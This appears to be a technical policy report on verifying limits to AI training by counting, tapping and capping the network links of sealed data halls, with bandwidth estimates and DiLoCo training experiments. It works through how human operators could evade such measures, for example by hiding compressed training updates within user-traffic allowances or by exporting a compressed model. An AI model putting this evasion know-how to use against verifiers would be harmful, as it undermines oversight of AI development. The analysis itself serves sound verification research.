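# Monitoring and limiting the data links that leave a sealed AI data hall

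## What the links are and why a verifier would watch them

Monitoring the data links of an AI data hall is a proposed way to verify agreements that limit the training of AI models. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Inspectors can visit the buildings that house the chips, so the hardware is easier to check than the software or the data. Under the proposals, the operator of a data hall declares its chips to a verifier, which might be a rival government or an international inspectorate. The verifier then seals the hall by controlling or inspecting its physical boundary, and monitors what crosses it. No such agreement is in force. The literature on how one might work is new, and much of it comes from a few groups, including RAND, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

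A hall needs an outside connection to serve its customers, and that connection is the weak point. An operator could link the hall to a second stock of chips that the verifier doesn't know about and train one model on both. Inspectors in the hall would still count the number of chips they expected. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate two tasks for a verifier concerned with undeclared computing: accounting for all use of the data centres it knows about, and establishing that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Neither task alone covers a shared training run, because part of the run happens in a known hall and part somewhere else.

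The verifier can reach only one end of the line, and has reason to watch it because the hidden end is hard to find from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of detection methods, notes that a continuous load of 10 megawatts, enough for several thousand AI chips, is visible to the electricity utility but blends in with other data centres of that size, which one estimate puts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide.

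### Three violations that need a link

If an agreement exempts halls below a certain size, or checks them only lightly, an operator could build many such halls and link them for a single run. Ten halls of 5,000 chips, each below the limit, would form a cluster of 50,000. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use sites of about 5,000 chips as their example of compute that could be combined for a large run. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers a much stricter proposal, to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and simulates an evader who links clusters just below that limit over consumer-grade internet lines. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that splitting a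 run across sites reduces efficiency only slightly, and so want small data centres checked as well as large ones. A verifier can watch links only at sites it knows about, and Rahman's clusters would not be registered, so preventing this violation depends as much on where the size limit is set as on monitoring the links.

An operator could also use a declared hall for a hidden project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a team that does its forbidden research on secret clusters, then uses the larger, monitored clusters for big training runs because those need so much computing. Very little data has to cross the boundary during the run. Code, training data and perhaps a starting model go in beforehand, and the finished model comes out once. A data rate cap too low for a run split across several sites might only delay that single export, so a limit on total outgoing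 volume, or a record of what left, would address this violation more directly.

The remaining possibility, a small hidden site that adds its chips to a large hall's own run, helps the operator least. If the hall holds 100,000 chips and the hidden site 5,000 of the same kind, the run speeds up by at most 5 per cent, before any loss from the slow line between them. A run of 100 days would finish in about 95. An operator able to misuse the hall in this way could instead train there for five more days, without building a secret site or a line that inspectors might find. The extra chips would matter if the agreement measured computing so finely that another 5 per cent would breach it, or if the hidden site were far bigger, which would also make it far harder to hide.

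A hidden site with hardly any AI chips can still be useful to an evader as a hub for other sites. Scher and Thiergart assume that a server outside all the limits keeps the master copy of the model while restricted chips do most of the computing. One such server could connect a dozen declared halls.

### How a training run splits across chips

A model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta that many calculations in this field use as an example, has 405 billion of them. At each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and calculate how much to raise or lower each weight. This list of proposed changes, called the gradient, has one entry per weight, so it is about as large as the model.

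The most common way to divide the work of training is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own share of the batch. Before the next step, the replicas average their gradients and apply the result, because otherwise they would become different models. In the simplest arrangement, which Scher and Thiergart use for their estimates, each replica sends its gradient to a central server and receives the average back. At 16 bits per entry, a replica of Llama 3.1 405B sends about 810 gigabytes and receives the same amount every few seconds in ordinary training.

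Pipeline parallelism splits the model instead of the batch, with the first layers on one group of chips, the next layers on another, and so on. Each group sends the next an intermediate result for each token (a word or piece of a word) and later receives a correction of the same size. For Llama, that result is 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes per token in each direction. The traffic therefore grows with the amount of text in the run and the width of the model, while the total number of weights matters much less. Scher and Thiergart, drawing on earlier theoretical work, note that data parallelism copes better with long delays on a link, because a replica communicates only twice per batch, while pipeline parallelism copes better with low-bandwidth links. An evader would choose between them based on the delay and bandwidth of the available link.

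Low-communication training is a variant of data parallelism in which replicas train separately for many steps and only occasionally exchange compressed updates. DiLoCo is the best-known method. Much of the disagreement about caps is over how much such methods can reduce communication.

Serving users, which engineers call inference, makes different demands on the links. Each copy of the model runs on its own group of chips and answers questions independently of the other copies. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) bases its case for caps mainly on this independence, because a verifier can isolate each copy without disrupting the service. The text also takes up very little data. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one, and a 1,000-token answer fits into about 2 kilobytes.

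Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, point out that a real chatbot service that streams its answers adds about 200 bytes of overhead to each token, which inflates the same answer to about 200 kilobytes. Even at that size, a single gradient of Llama 3.1 405B is as large as four million answers. The exception to this size gap is loading a new model into the hall, which transfers as much data as a gradient but happens rarely and goes in only one direction.

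A training run that stays inside one hall leaves few traces at the boundary. In discussing signals intelligence, *How to Catch a GPU* points out that such a run exchanges gradients on the internal network, and that an outsider could see only modest, intermittent traffic (dataset downloads, software updates, uploads of saved models). A run split across sites by ordinary methods has to send its gradients or intermediate results across the boundary regularly and in both directions. Link measures try to exploit this difference.

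### The ways out of a hall

Engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world north-south, and traffic among the machines inside it east-west. Most north-south traffic runs over fibre uplinks. In the layout that Cankaya and colleagues describe, the uplinks meet at a backbone router, which marks the edge of the hall's network. Traffic arrives there encrypted. A gateway further in removes the outer encryption, and the internal network carries the contents to the chips. A typical link at the edge of a data centre runs at 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s), fast enough to move Llama's whole gradient in a little over a minute. Large operators may have no single router to guard. Cankaya and colleagues cite Google's Espresso system, which handles traffic with the outside on many ordinary servers, and expect that any monitoring device would also have to be split into many smaller units.

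Management networks are easy to overlook. They are separate from the main network, and staff use them to restart machines, update their built-in software and read their temperatures. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their monitor covered only the main network card and the connections inside each server, and that a complete one would have to cover every physical network card and the management networks too. A forgotten management line could leak a lot of data, because standard Ethernet cable typically carries 1 Gb/s or more.

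Chips read training data from storage servers and periodically write saved copies of the model back to them. If those servers are outside the seal, their links legitimately need high bandwidth, and a saved copy of a model is about as large as a gradient. The verifier would have to bring the storage inside the seal or explain how it distinguishes saved copies from gradients.

Links to sister buildings make it unclear where the boundary lies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of rules for protecting highly valuable models from theft, describes a network that is cut off from all external networks but spans several distant facilities over encrypted lines. An operator could honestly call such a network isolated while a training run stretched across half a continent. Which cables count as boundary links depends on whether the verifier draws the boundary around a room, a building or a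 campus. A wider boundary leaves fewer links to watch but more space to inspect.

Some paths need no network cable. The same standard mentions, as a speculative example, distributed training in which staff carry the gradients between sites once a day on physical media. One drive carrying 810 gigabytes out of the hall each day averages 75 megabits per second. Data could also leave by radio or through signals on the power supply.

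### Counting, tapping and capping

Counting the links means finding every one that crosses the boundary and recording its capacity. Inspectors do this in person, with torches and cable plans. The capacities add up to an upper limit on how much data the hall can exchange. A count doesn't show how much of that capacity is used, because an idle fibre looks the same to an inspector as a full one. The count also goes out of date as soon as someone lays another cable.

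Tapping means copying or recording what passes. A passive tap splits off some of the light in a fibre, while an active tap receives the traffic and sends it on. Either can show the verifier the volume and timing of the traffic, but usually not its content, because most of what crosses the boundary is encrypted. Cankaya and colleagues would place the tap behind the gateway that removes the encryption, and would give the verifier only hashes, which are short fingerprints that can't be used to reconstruct the data. If the verifier later challenges a fingerprint, the operator has to produce data that match it, and trusted machines can then re-run the work to see whether the declared inputs give the recorded outputs. This arrangement can expose a lie about what the hall did, but only after the fact, and it has trouble with covert channels, in which the operator hides data inside answers that look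 innocent.

Capping means limiting a link's data rate or total volume. A cap takes effect immediately and requires no judgement about content. Scher and Thiergart regard this as its main advantage, because the verifier never accesses the algorithms, weights or data. Ignoring content also makes a cap imprecise. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, it can separate training from serving but cannot distinguish serving one model from serving another. Any traffic under the limit passes unexamined, and an operator can make up for a slow link by training longer.

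Taps and caps both depend on an accurate count of the lines, because a line that the inspectors missed will have neither. Cankaya and colleagues state that their whole design assumes the monitored gateway is the only way for data to leave the facility.

### From the fixed set to the building's edge

The idea started with chips rather than buildings, when Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the "fixed set" in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a small group of chips, called a pod, that can exchange data at high speed only with each other. Communication with anything outside the pod is severely restricted. The chips would test themselves for tampering, such as altered built-in software or an extra chip in the pod, and would stop working if they found any. A buyer could use a pod for modest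 jobs but could not easily combine hundreds of pods into a supercomputer.

O'Gara and colleagues also described an adjustable version, in which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips it talks to and a regulator can raise or lower the number it may connect to. They saw problems with both versions. Chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators must keep replacing them, which is difficult if the set is supposed to stay fixed. A few compromised devices could also smuggle averaged gradients between pods, so an attacker would not need to do much tampering, even if it were expensive.

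Both versions place the control in the chips. Scher and Thiergart instead proposed putting it in the network equipment. They suggested grouping chips into pods of, for example, 128, with a physical switch on the connection between pods that allows either a very slow link or a normal fast one. Cameras and visiting inspectors would confirm the switch's position. A verifier could apply this to chips already in use if it could get into the building. However, an operator could also remove the switch, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a country that changed its mind about a treaty could quickly undo the arrangement.

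The following year, Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification, each meant to provide evidence of compliance on its own. The layers are taps, security features in the chips, sensors for physical quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The taps would intercept data passing between AI chips and check it against what the operator had declared. They thought such devices could be added to existing hardware, but listed both the devices and the methods for analysing their output as unsolved research problems.

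In 2026 Cankaya and colleagues moved the tap to the edge of the building, where all traffic between the cluster and the outside world has to pass. Their aim is therefore narrower. They want to make it infeasible to carry the results of undeclared work out through the tapped links, and they treat the search for hidden chips elsewhere as out of scope. Sarbakysh and Moskvin returned to caps the same summer, this time with small-scale working equipment.

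A cap around a pod of 128 chips hinders large training runs, whether they stay inside the hall or extend beyond it. If the control moves out to the building's edge, as a cap or a tap, it no longer hinders runs that stay inside. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which exceeds most of the regulatory thresholds that governments have set or researchers have proposed, on 16,384 H100 chips. A sealed hall with 100,000 comparable chips could train an equivalent model without outside help once it had the training text. Even a pod cap leaves the operator free to train whatever fits within one pod, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge.

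Measures on the boundary links do not restrain what the hall computes on its own. For that, a verifier needs checks inside the hall, such as tapping the internal network, re-running recorded work, or monitoring electricity use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) sets up power monitoring as a statistical test of whether a facility has replaced serving with training, based on the regular rhythm of training steps in its power draw. The signal disappears if the power-delivery equipment suppresses frequencies close to that rhythm.

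## Calculations of how low a cap would have to be

A useful cap is higher than the traffic that users need and lower than the traffic that a training run needs. Scher and Thiergart calculated both amounts for a pod of 128 H100 chips and one model, Llama 3.1 405B. Llama is a good example because Meta published how its training run was set up and how fast the finished model ran, though it dates from 2024 and is far behind today's best models.

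### One pod, one model

The pod size comes from Meta's training run, in which each replica occupied 128 chips most of the time. At each step the pod has to send its gradient, 812 gigabytes by Scher and Thiergart's count, and receive the same amount back. A step took 6.2 seconds, so the link would have to carry 131 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction.

To estimate user traffic, Scher and Thiergart started from Meta's report that 16 chips read about 5,000 tokens of input per second. A pod of 128 chips would read 40,000 tokens per second, or 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s) at 17 bits per token. Writing answers is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 chips, so the pod would send out only 17 KB/s. They used the higher figure for both directions to be safe. As a cross-check, they calculated that a pod in Meta's training run, which read 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens at every step,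 took in 45 KB/s of text.

Ordinary training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving users, so the exact level of the cap would hardly matter.

### Allowing for low-communication training

For low-communication training, Scher and Thiergart assume that an evader can make each update 100 times smaller through compression and exchange updates once every 100 steps instead of at every step. They also assume that the transfer runs in the background while the chips keep computing. The pod then has to move 8.12 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes per second (MB/s), which shrinks the gap between training and serving from a factor of 1.5 million to about 150.

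The proposed cap is 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), or 125 KB/s, in each direction. This is a little under one and a half times what text for users needs. A compressed update would take 18 hours to send instead of 620 seconds, and a three-month run would lengthen to about 26 years.

The combined saving of 10,000 times is the least certain number in this calculation. The figure of 100 steps comes from experiments with models of up to about a billion weights, and the compression figure comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a model after its main training. Scher and Thiergart multiplied the two because they expect such methods to work together, and they call the resulting adjustment a large source of error. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* gives a saving of only about 100 times for an improved version of DiLoCo that also compresses gradients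 to 4 bits. Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives a much larger saving. He thinks that infrequent exchanges save at least 1,000 times and compression at least another 100, though he expects the compression to need more research. Together that would be 100,000 times. Under a 1 Mb/s cap, a run would be about 10,000 times slower than normal using Epoch AI's figure, but only about 10 times slower using Clymer's.

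An evader could also wait longer between exchanges. If each pod could train alone for 10,000 steps, it would compute for 17 hours while an 18-hour transfer ran in the background, and the cap would slow training only slightly. Only training experiments can show whether a large model still learns well with exchanges this far apart.

### Splitting the model between pods

Scher and Thiergart also checked pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds some of the model's layers. They imagine an operator who claims to serve users from 128 pods but uses them to train one model 128 times as deep as Llama. To favour the evader, they make the model narrow, so that the intermediate result for each token is 5,000 numbers instead of Llama's 16,384. A 125 KB/s line can carry 12.5 such results per second. Even if compression raised this to 1,250, the run would process tokens about 2,000 times more slowly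 than Meta's Llama run, which processed 2.6 million per second.

That comparison overstates the cap's effect, because Meta's run used the same number of chips, 16,384, to train a far smaller model. If the deeper model had 128 times as many weights, those chips could train it at only about 20,000 tokens per second without a cap. A cap of 1,250 tokens per second would therefore slow the run 16-fold rather than 2,000-fold. Without the hypothetical compression, the slowdown would still be about 1,600-fold. Scher and Thiergart note that a model's width grows more slowly than its total number of weights, so pipeline traffic becomes relatively lighter as models grow.

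### Getting the model into the pod

A pod can't serve anyone until it has the model, and at 125 KB/s Llama would take about 75 days to arrive. Scher and Thiergart suggest timed windows, in which a switch opens the fast connection, for example once every 48 hours. They leave the details to later work, but whether the cap works depends on them. A single 812-gigabyte transfer every 48 hours would move 37 times as much data as the capped line could carry in that time. If data could flow both ways during the window, the operator could exchange a complete, uncompressed gradient, provided that each pod could train alone for about 28,000 steps between windows.

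A verifier can make the window much less useful to an evader. Loading only moves data in, so the outgoing line can stay slow throughout. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the operator first load the weights onto a server the verifier trusts, and that server would check that the agreement allows them before sending them on. Clymer would exempt models on an approved list from the cap. A one-way rule alone would let a hidden site use the window to send in freshly trained weights, but either check would stop this.

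### How much traffic users need

Newer systems need more user bandwidth than the Llama example suggests. Sarbakysh and Moskvin repeated the calculation for DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Its gradient is 1.342 terabytes, so with an assumed step of 10 seconds, training needs 134 GB/s in each direction, almost the same as for Llama. But current hardware can process up to about 10,000 tokens per second per chip for this model, compared with roughly 300 in the Llama example. A group of 72 chips therefore needs about 1.4 MB/s to serve its users.

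User traffic is between 11 and 12 Mb/s, more than ten times Scher and Thiergart's cap and slightly above the threshold of 1–10 Mb/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest. If low-communication methods also reduce training traffic by a factor of 10,000 here, training needs 13.4 MB/s, only about nine times as much as the users. A cap that left just enough room for users would then slow the run about ninefold. Faster serving narrows the gap because each chip handles more legitimate text while the gradient stays the same size.

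Clymer instead estimated user traffic from company-wide figures. Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month and had computing power equal to roughly 3 million H100s in late 2025. That works out at about 6,000 tokens, or 20 KB, per second for a rack equivalent to 100 H100s. (Clymer's post gives 12 billion tokens per second, evidently a slip.) He suggests a cap of 100 KB/s per rack. His average covers all of Google's chips, including any that were training models or idle, so a rack busy serving users would need more than the average.

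These estimates count little besides the text, but real services send a lot of other data with it. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* uses DeepSeek's published serving speeds to estimate that 256 chips generate 385,000 tokens per second. In a common streaming format, each token with its labels takes up about 250 bytes, so they would send out 96 MB/s, or about 0.77 Gb/s.

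*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from Lucid Computing, which is developing the system described, assumes less packaging. It triples the size of the raw text and gets 5–6 MB/s of input for a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips.

| Estimate | Chips | What it counts | Traffic | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | about 100 | Google's average text volume | 20 KB/s | 0.2 KB/s |
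| Scher and Thiergart | 128 | Llama input, no packaging | 85 KB/s | 0.7 KB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 72 | DeepSeek-R1 text, no packaging | 1.4 MB/s | 20 KB/s |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | Input text with some packaging | 5–6 MB/s | about 75 KB/s |
| Cankaya | 256 | Output text with full packaging | 96 MB/s | 375 KB/s |

The highest estimate per chip is almost 2,000 times the lowest. Part of the spread comes from faster chips and models, which a verifier has to accept. Part comes from the labels packaged with each token, which an operator could avoid by sending bare token numbers across the boundary and having a server outside add the labels. Scher and Thiergart think compression could shrink text further, from 17 bits per token to less than one. A verifier who insisted on compact messages could set a much lower cap, but the operator would have to change its software.

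### From a pod to a whole hall

These estimates all concern a small group of chips. A cap on the lines leaving the building has to allow for everything inside it, which changes the result. The hall-level figures below are unpublished and come from simple arithmetic on the published numbers.

User traffic grows with the number of chips. At 85 KB/s per pod, a hall of 100,000 chips needs about 66 MB/s for text. Update traffic does not grow in the same way, because the chips can average their gradients over the hall's fast internal network and send out one combined update. The hall then acts as a single replica, and with Scher and Thiergart's two savings its updates need 13.1 MB/s, the same as one pod's. A cap high enough for the user traffic would therefore be about five times what the updates need.

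The hall size at which the two kinds of traffic are equal is the update traffic divided by the user traffic per chip:

13.1 MB/s ÷ 0.66 KB/s per chip ≈ 20,000 chips

A cap still hinders the run below that size. If the verifier sets it at exactly what the users need, a hall of 10,000 chips could exchange updates at half the necessary speed, and a hall of 1,000 chips at a twentieth. Slowing the run a hundredfold, as Scher and Thiergart intended, would require each capped group to have no more than about 200 chips.

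This calculation assumes that exchanges stay 620 seconds apart. A large hall could use its extra chips to finish each step sooner, so more steps would pass between exchanges. With 100,000 chips and Meta's batch size, a step would take about one second, and the hall would train alone for about 600 steps instead of 100. That is only slightly more than the 500 steps in the original DiLoCo experiments, although those used a tiny model. If the hall had to exchange every 100 steps, it would need about 80 MB/s, and the cap would slow it slightly.

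A hall-level cap still works well against ways of splitting the run other than low-communication data parallelism. Ordinary data parallelism would need 131 GB/s, about 2,000 times the cap of 66 MB/s. In pipeline parallelism, the capped line could pass Llama's intermediate results for only about 2,000 tokens per second, while the hall's chips could train on roughly 16 million per second. Compressing those results 100-fold would still leave the run about 80 times slower than the chips allow. The cap's weakness against low-communication data parallelism depends heavily on the model and on how the operator packages its messages.

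| Case | User traffic, 100,000 chips | Update traffic | Hall size at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, compact text | 66 MB/s | 13.1 MB/s | about 20,000 chips |
| Training a model ten times larger, same user traffic | 66 MB/s | 131 MB/s | about 200,000 chips |
| DeepSeek-R1, compact text | 2 GB/s | 13.4 MB/s | about 670 chips |
| Llama updates, fully packaged text | 37.5 GB/s | 13.1 MB/s | about 35 chips |
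| Model ten times larger, fully packaged text | 37.5 GB/s | 131 MB/s | about 350 chips |

A larger model makes the verifier's job easier, since its updates are larger. The second row assumes that the hall serves as much text as before, for instance from a smaller model. If it served the larger model, and that model used all its weights for every token, each chip would handle about a tenth as many tokens. User traffic would fall to 6.6 MB/s, and the two kinds of traffic would not be equal until the hall had about 2 million chips. An operator who wanted a high cap would therefore have a reason to declare that it serves small, fast models.

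With fully packaged text, a cap on the building's lines would do almost nothing to stop low-communication training, because the hall's users would need nearly 3,000 times as much bandwidth as the updates. Ordinary training needs 131 GB/s, only three and a half times the users' 37.5 GB/s, so even that would fit alongside the users' traffic in a hall of about 350,000 chips. Cankaya estimates the edge traffic of a site with 200,000 chips at about 600 Gb/s, or 75 GB/s. He finds this encouraging because a tap can easily handle that much traffic, but it is far too high for a useful cap.

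The hall sizes in the table are inversely proportional to the assumed saving. The first row gives 20,000 chips for a saving of 10,000 times, which would rise to about 2 million chips with Epoch AI's saving of 100 times and fall to about 2,000 with the saving of 100,000 times that follows from Clymer's figures.

### Separate limits for each direction

Scher and Thiergart suggest different limits for incoming and outgoing data. In the Llama example, a pod reads up to 85 KB/s but writes only 17 KB/s. A replica in a shared run must send as much as it receives, so the slower direction limits the run's speed. With the same margin that Scher and Thiergart leave for input, the outgoing cap could be 25 KB/s. A compressed update would then take almost four days to leave the pod, and the run would be about 500 times slower than normal instead of 100.

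The advantage also applies to a whole hall. If the verifier bases the outgoing cap on the volume of answers alone, user traffic and update traffic are equal at about 100,000 chips instead of 20,000. A low outgoing cap would also let the operator keep a faster incoming line, so models would load faster. However, reinforcement learning can make good use of such a connection, with new weights coming in and only text going out.

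The benefit also depends on compact answers. Cankaya estimates that nearly all the packaging is on the outgoing side, because the service wraps each token of an answer separately, while a user's whole question arrives in one message. With this packaging, outgoing traffic far exceeds incoming traffic, so the outgoing cap would have to be the looser of the two.

### Limits on total volume

A rate cap still allows a large total if the line runs day and night, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin combined their 1 MB/s threshold with an alert for any link that carries more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, an average of about 0.56 MB/s. They found the hourly total more reliable than momentary rate readings, since a monitor that samples every 15 seconds can miss short bursts. Under the hourly budget, the 8.12-gigabyte update from the Llama example would take about four hours to send, and the run would be roughly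 24 times slower than normal. A volume budget also suits honest operators whose traffic is uneven, because a short burst stays within the budget if the rest of the hour is quiet.

How low the cap must be depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and Thiergart compare their cap with a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, to limit uploads from a whole data centre so that a thief could not copy a model's weights. A cap that made every exchange of gradients take ten hours might deter a shared training run, but a cap that let a thief copy the whole model in ten hours would not prevent theft.

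The same difference matters for an operator who trains a forbidden model inside the hall and needs to get it out only once. A model of Llama's size could leave through a 66 MB/s boundary in about three and a half hours. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that a thief could compress a model to about one bit per weight. The compressed model would leave through the same boundary in 13 minutes, or through a pod's 1 Mb/s line in under five days. To stop a one-time export, the verifier would have to cap the total data leaving the hall over weeks or months at less than the size of the compressed model. At 17 KB/s per pod, the ordinary answers of a hall with 100,000 chips would reach that cap in about an hour.

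### Images and video

Text is the easiest kind of output to fit under a cap. Scher and Thiergart worry that images, sound and video would not fit under their cap, and they suggest keeping many pods text-only and monitoring the others more closely. Models could also receive images but answer only in text, which would keep the outgoing cap low. On Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test machines, a single image generator that received one request every two seconds produced bursts of about 700 KB/s, which is under their 1 MB/s threshold but more than five times Scher and Thiergart's cap. Video generation was less of a problem than image generation, because each clip takes so much computing that the machines send nothing for long stretches.

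Incoming images could matter more than generated ones. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack of 72 chips that mostly reads images would take in 30–60 MB/s, compared with 5–6 MB/s for text. An allowance large enough for those images would also let through the compressed updates of a Llama-sized run, which need 13.1 MB/s.

### Why the caps may have to go inside the hall

All the hall-level figures depend on the chips pooling their gradients before anything leaves the building. A cap on each pod prevents this. With 781 pods each capped at 1 Mb/s, the hall could still send out 98 MB/s in total, far more than the 13.1 MB/s that a shared run requires. But the pods would have to combine their gradients over the same slow links before they had a joint update to send, and a pod acting as a separate replica would be limited to 1 Mb/s.

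Pod caps are harder to install than a cap at the building's edge because the verifier needs hundreds of devices instead of a few, and has to check the cables between pods as well as those that leave the hall. The pods also have to match the way the operator serves its models. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek generates answers on units of 18 servers, or 144 chips at eight per server, and processes questions on separate units of four servers. A pod of 128 chips would split one of the larger units, whose chips exchange far more data with each other than with users.

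Lucid Computing uses smaller pods, with 72 chips in one rack, but allows each pod 1 Gb/s in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds. That is 1,000 times Scher and Thiergart's cap and is meant to leave room for image-heavy work. At that rate, loading Llama would take less than two hours. The design relies on limited memory as well as limited bandwidth. Lucid sizes each pod to serve a model of 6 trillion weights, its estimate for a current frontier model. Training a model ten times larger would take about 480 terabytes of fast memory, as much as 36 pods combined, so the operator would have to spread each copy of the model over many pods and send intermediate results through the capped links at every step.

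Under Lucid Computing's assumptions, each token would cross between pods 70 times on its way through the layers and back, carrying 32 kilobytes each time. A 1 Gb/s link could then support only about 55 tokens per second per pod, against 12,000 without a cap, so the run would be about 220 times slower. The design adds a router that sends each incoming request to a random pod, so most intermediate results would reach a pod that holds the wrong layers. With the router, and after allowing for compression and extra memory, the brief gives a minimum slowdown of about 350 times. That could drop to about 25 times if the operator could choose which pods sit behind which router, so the brief recommends that auditors assign them at random and reshuffle them regularly. These numbers need independent checking, because Lucid Computing states that an AI research tool generated the analysis and that nobody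 has yet built or attacked the design.

The design offers much less protection against smaller models. Lucid Computing excludes training within a single pod from its claims, but the brief says that the cap and router would still keep such a run from spreading efficiently over many pods. The Llama figures suggest that it could spread efficiently anyway. A replica of that size fits into one rack, and sending its 8.12-gigabyte update at 1 Gb/s would take about 65 of the 620 seconds available. The random router would not prevent this either, because every pod needs the same averaged update.

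## Training experiments over slow links

How well a cap on a large hall's data links would work depends mainly on how far an evader can reduce the communication that training needs. Scher and Thiergart assumed a reduction by a factor of 10,000, which they extrapolated from experiments on small models. Researchers have since trained larger models over ordinary internet connections and published the settings, which can be used to check that assumption. Almost all of these runs use some form of DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

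### How a round of DiLoCo works

A round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, H, with no contact with the others. It uses an ordinary optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. This update has one number per weight, so without compression it is as large as a gradient.
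4. The sites average their updates, either through a central server or by passing pieces around a ring.
5. A second optimiser, called the outer optimiser, applies the average to the shared copy of the model.
6. Every site replaces its weights with the new shared copy and starts the next round.

If θ stands for the weights at the start of the round, and θ₁ to θₖ for the weights of the k sites after H steps, the exchange computes:

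Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + … + (θ − θₖ)] ÷ k

new shared weights = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

Douillard and colleagues got the best results using Nesterov momentum as the outer optimiser, while just averaging the sites' weights worked poorly. Nesterov momentum carries part of the earlier updates forward, so the shared model keeps moving in a direction common to several rounds.

The average data rate that a site needs, in each direction, is:

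average rate = update size ÷ (compression factor × time between exchanges)

Scher and Thiergart's figures for Llama 3.1 405B are an update of 812 gigabytes and a training step of 6.2 seconds. If the sites exchange uncompressed updates every 500 steps, or 3,100 seconds, each site needs 262 MB/s. Ordinary training, which exchanges updates every step, needs 500 times as much. A hall of 100,000 chips needs only 66 MB/s to serve text to its users, a quarter of the 262 MB/s, so an evader hiding the updates within that allowance would also have to compress them.

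### The first tests, on small models

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models of 60 to 400 million weights, the largest about a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million weights and exchanged updates every 500 steps, 128 times in all. They measured quality by perplexity, which is lower for better models. A perplexity of 15 means the model's average uncertainty about the next token equals that of a choice among 15 equally likely tokens.

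DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, better than the 15.30 of an ordinary run that used the same amount of text and computing but shared gradients at every step. Another ordinary run used the same text and computing with smaller batches and eight times as many steps. It reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore used text and computing less efficiently than ordinary training with smaller batches.

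The team also varied the interval between exchanges from 50 to 2,000 steps. At 1,000 steps, perplexity was only 2.9 per cent higher than at 50. An evader who exchanged updates only during the loading windows, which occur every 48 hours, would need an interval 14 times longer than the longest tested.

Missed exchanges did little harm, raising perplexity by 2.1 per cent when each worker had a 50 per cent chance of failing to send its update. Adding workers improved the result, but only slightly beyond eight. All these experiments varied how often the workers communicated, but not the speed of the link between them.

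### INTELLECT-1 and the open internet

Prime Intellect, a start-up that pools computing from many contributors, released OpenDiLoCo, an open-source version of the method, in 2024. It then used DiLoCo to train a model of 10 billion weights, which Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) describe in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*. The run processed 1 trillion tokens in 42 days. It used up to 14 machines on three continents, each with eight H100 chips, and the bandwidth available between them ranged from 500 Mb/s to 4 Gb/s.

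The machines trained alone for 100 steps, which took 38 minutes, and then stopped to exchange updates. A typical exchange took 103 seconds when all the machines were in the United States and 469 seconds when they spanned three continents. The chips spent 96 per cent of the time computing in the first case and 83 per cent in the second.

Before sending an update, each machine rounded its numbers from 32 bits to 8, which shrank the update from 40 gigabytes to 10. In the worldwide arrangement, 10 gigabytes every 46 minutes averages 3.6 MB/s. Passing the data around a ring nearly doubled the traffic, so each machine sent about 7 MB/s on average.

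Jaghouar and colleagues put the total saving at a factor of 400, by multiplying a factor of 100 from the interval by a factor of four from the rounding. Scher and Thiergart's calculation starts from gradients of 16 bits per entry instead of 32, so the rounding saves only a factor of two and the total is 200.

Nobody trained the same model in the ordinary way for comparison, so the effect on quality is hard to judge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 per cent. Two older Meta models, also trained on 1 trillion tokens, scored 35.1 per cent (7 billion weights) and 46.9 per cent (13 billion). On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3 per cent and the smaller Meta model 78.2 per cent. Differences in the training text could explain either gap. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) concluded in *Distributed and Decentralised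 Training* that models from such open runs lagged behind others of their size. They thought it unclear how much this showed about the method, because the organisers had mainly wanted to show that a worldwide run was possible.

### Smoothing out the traffic

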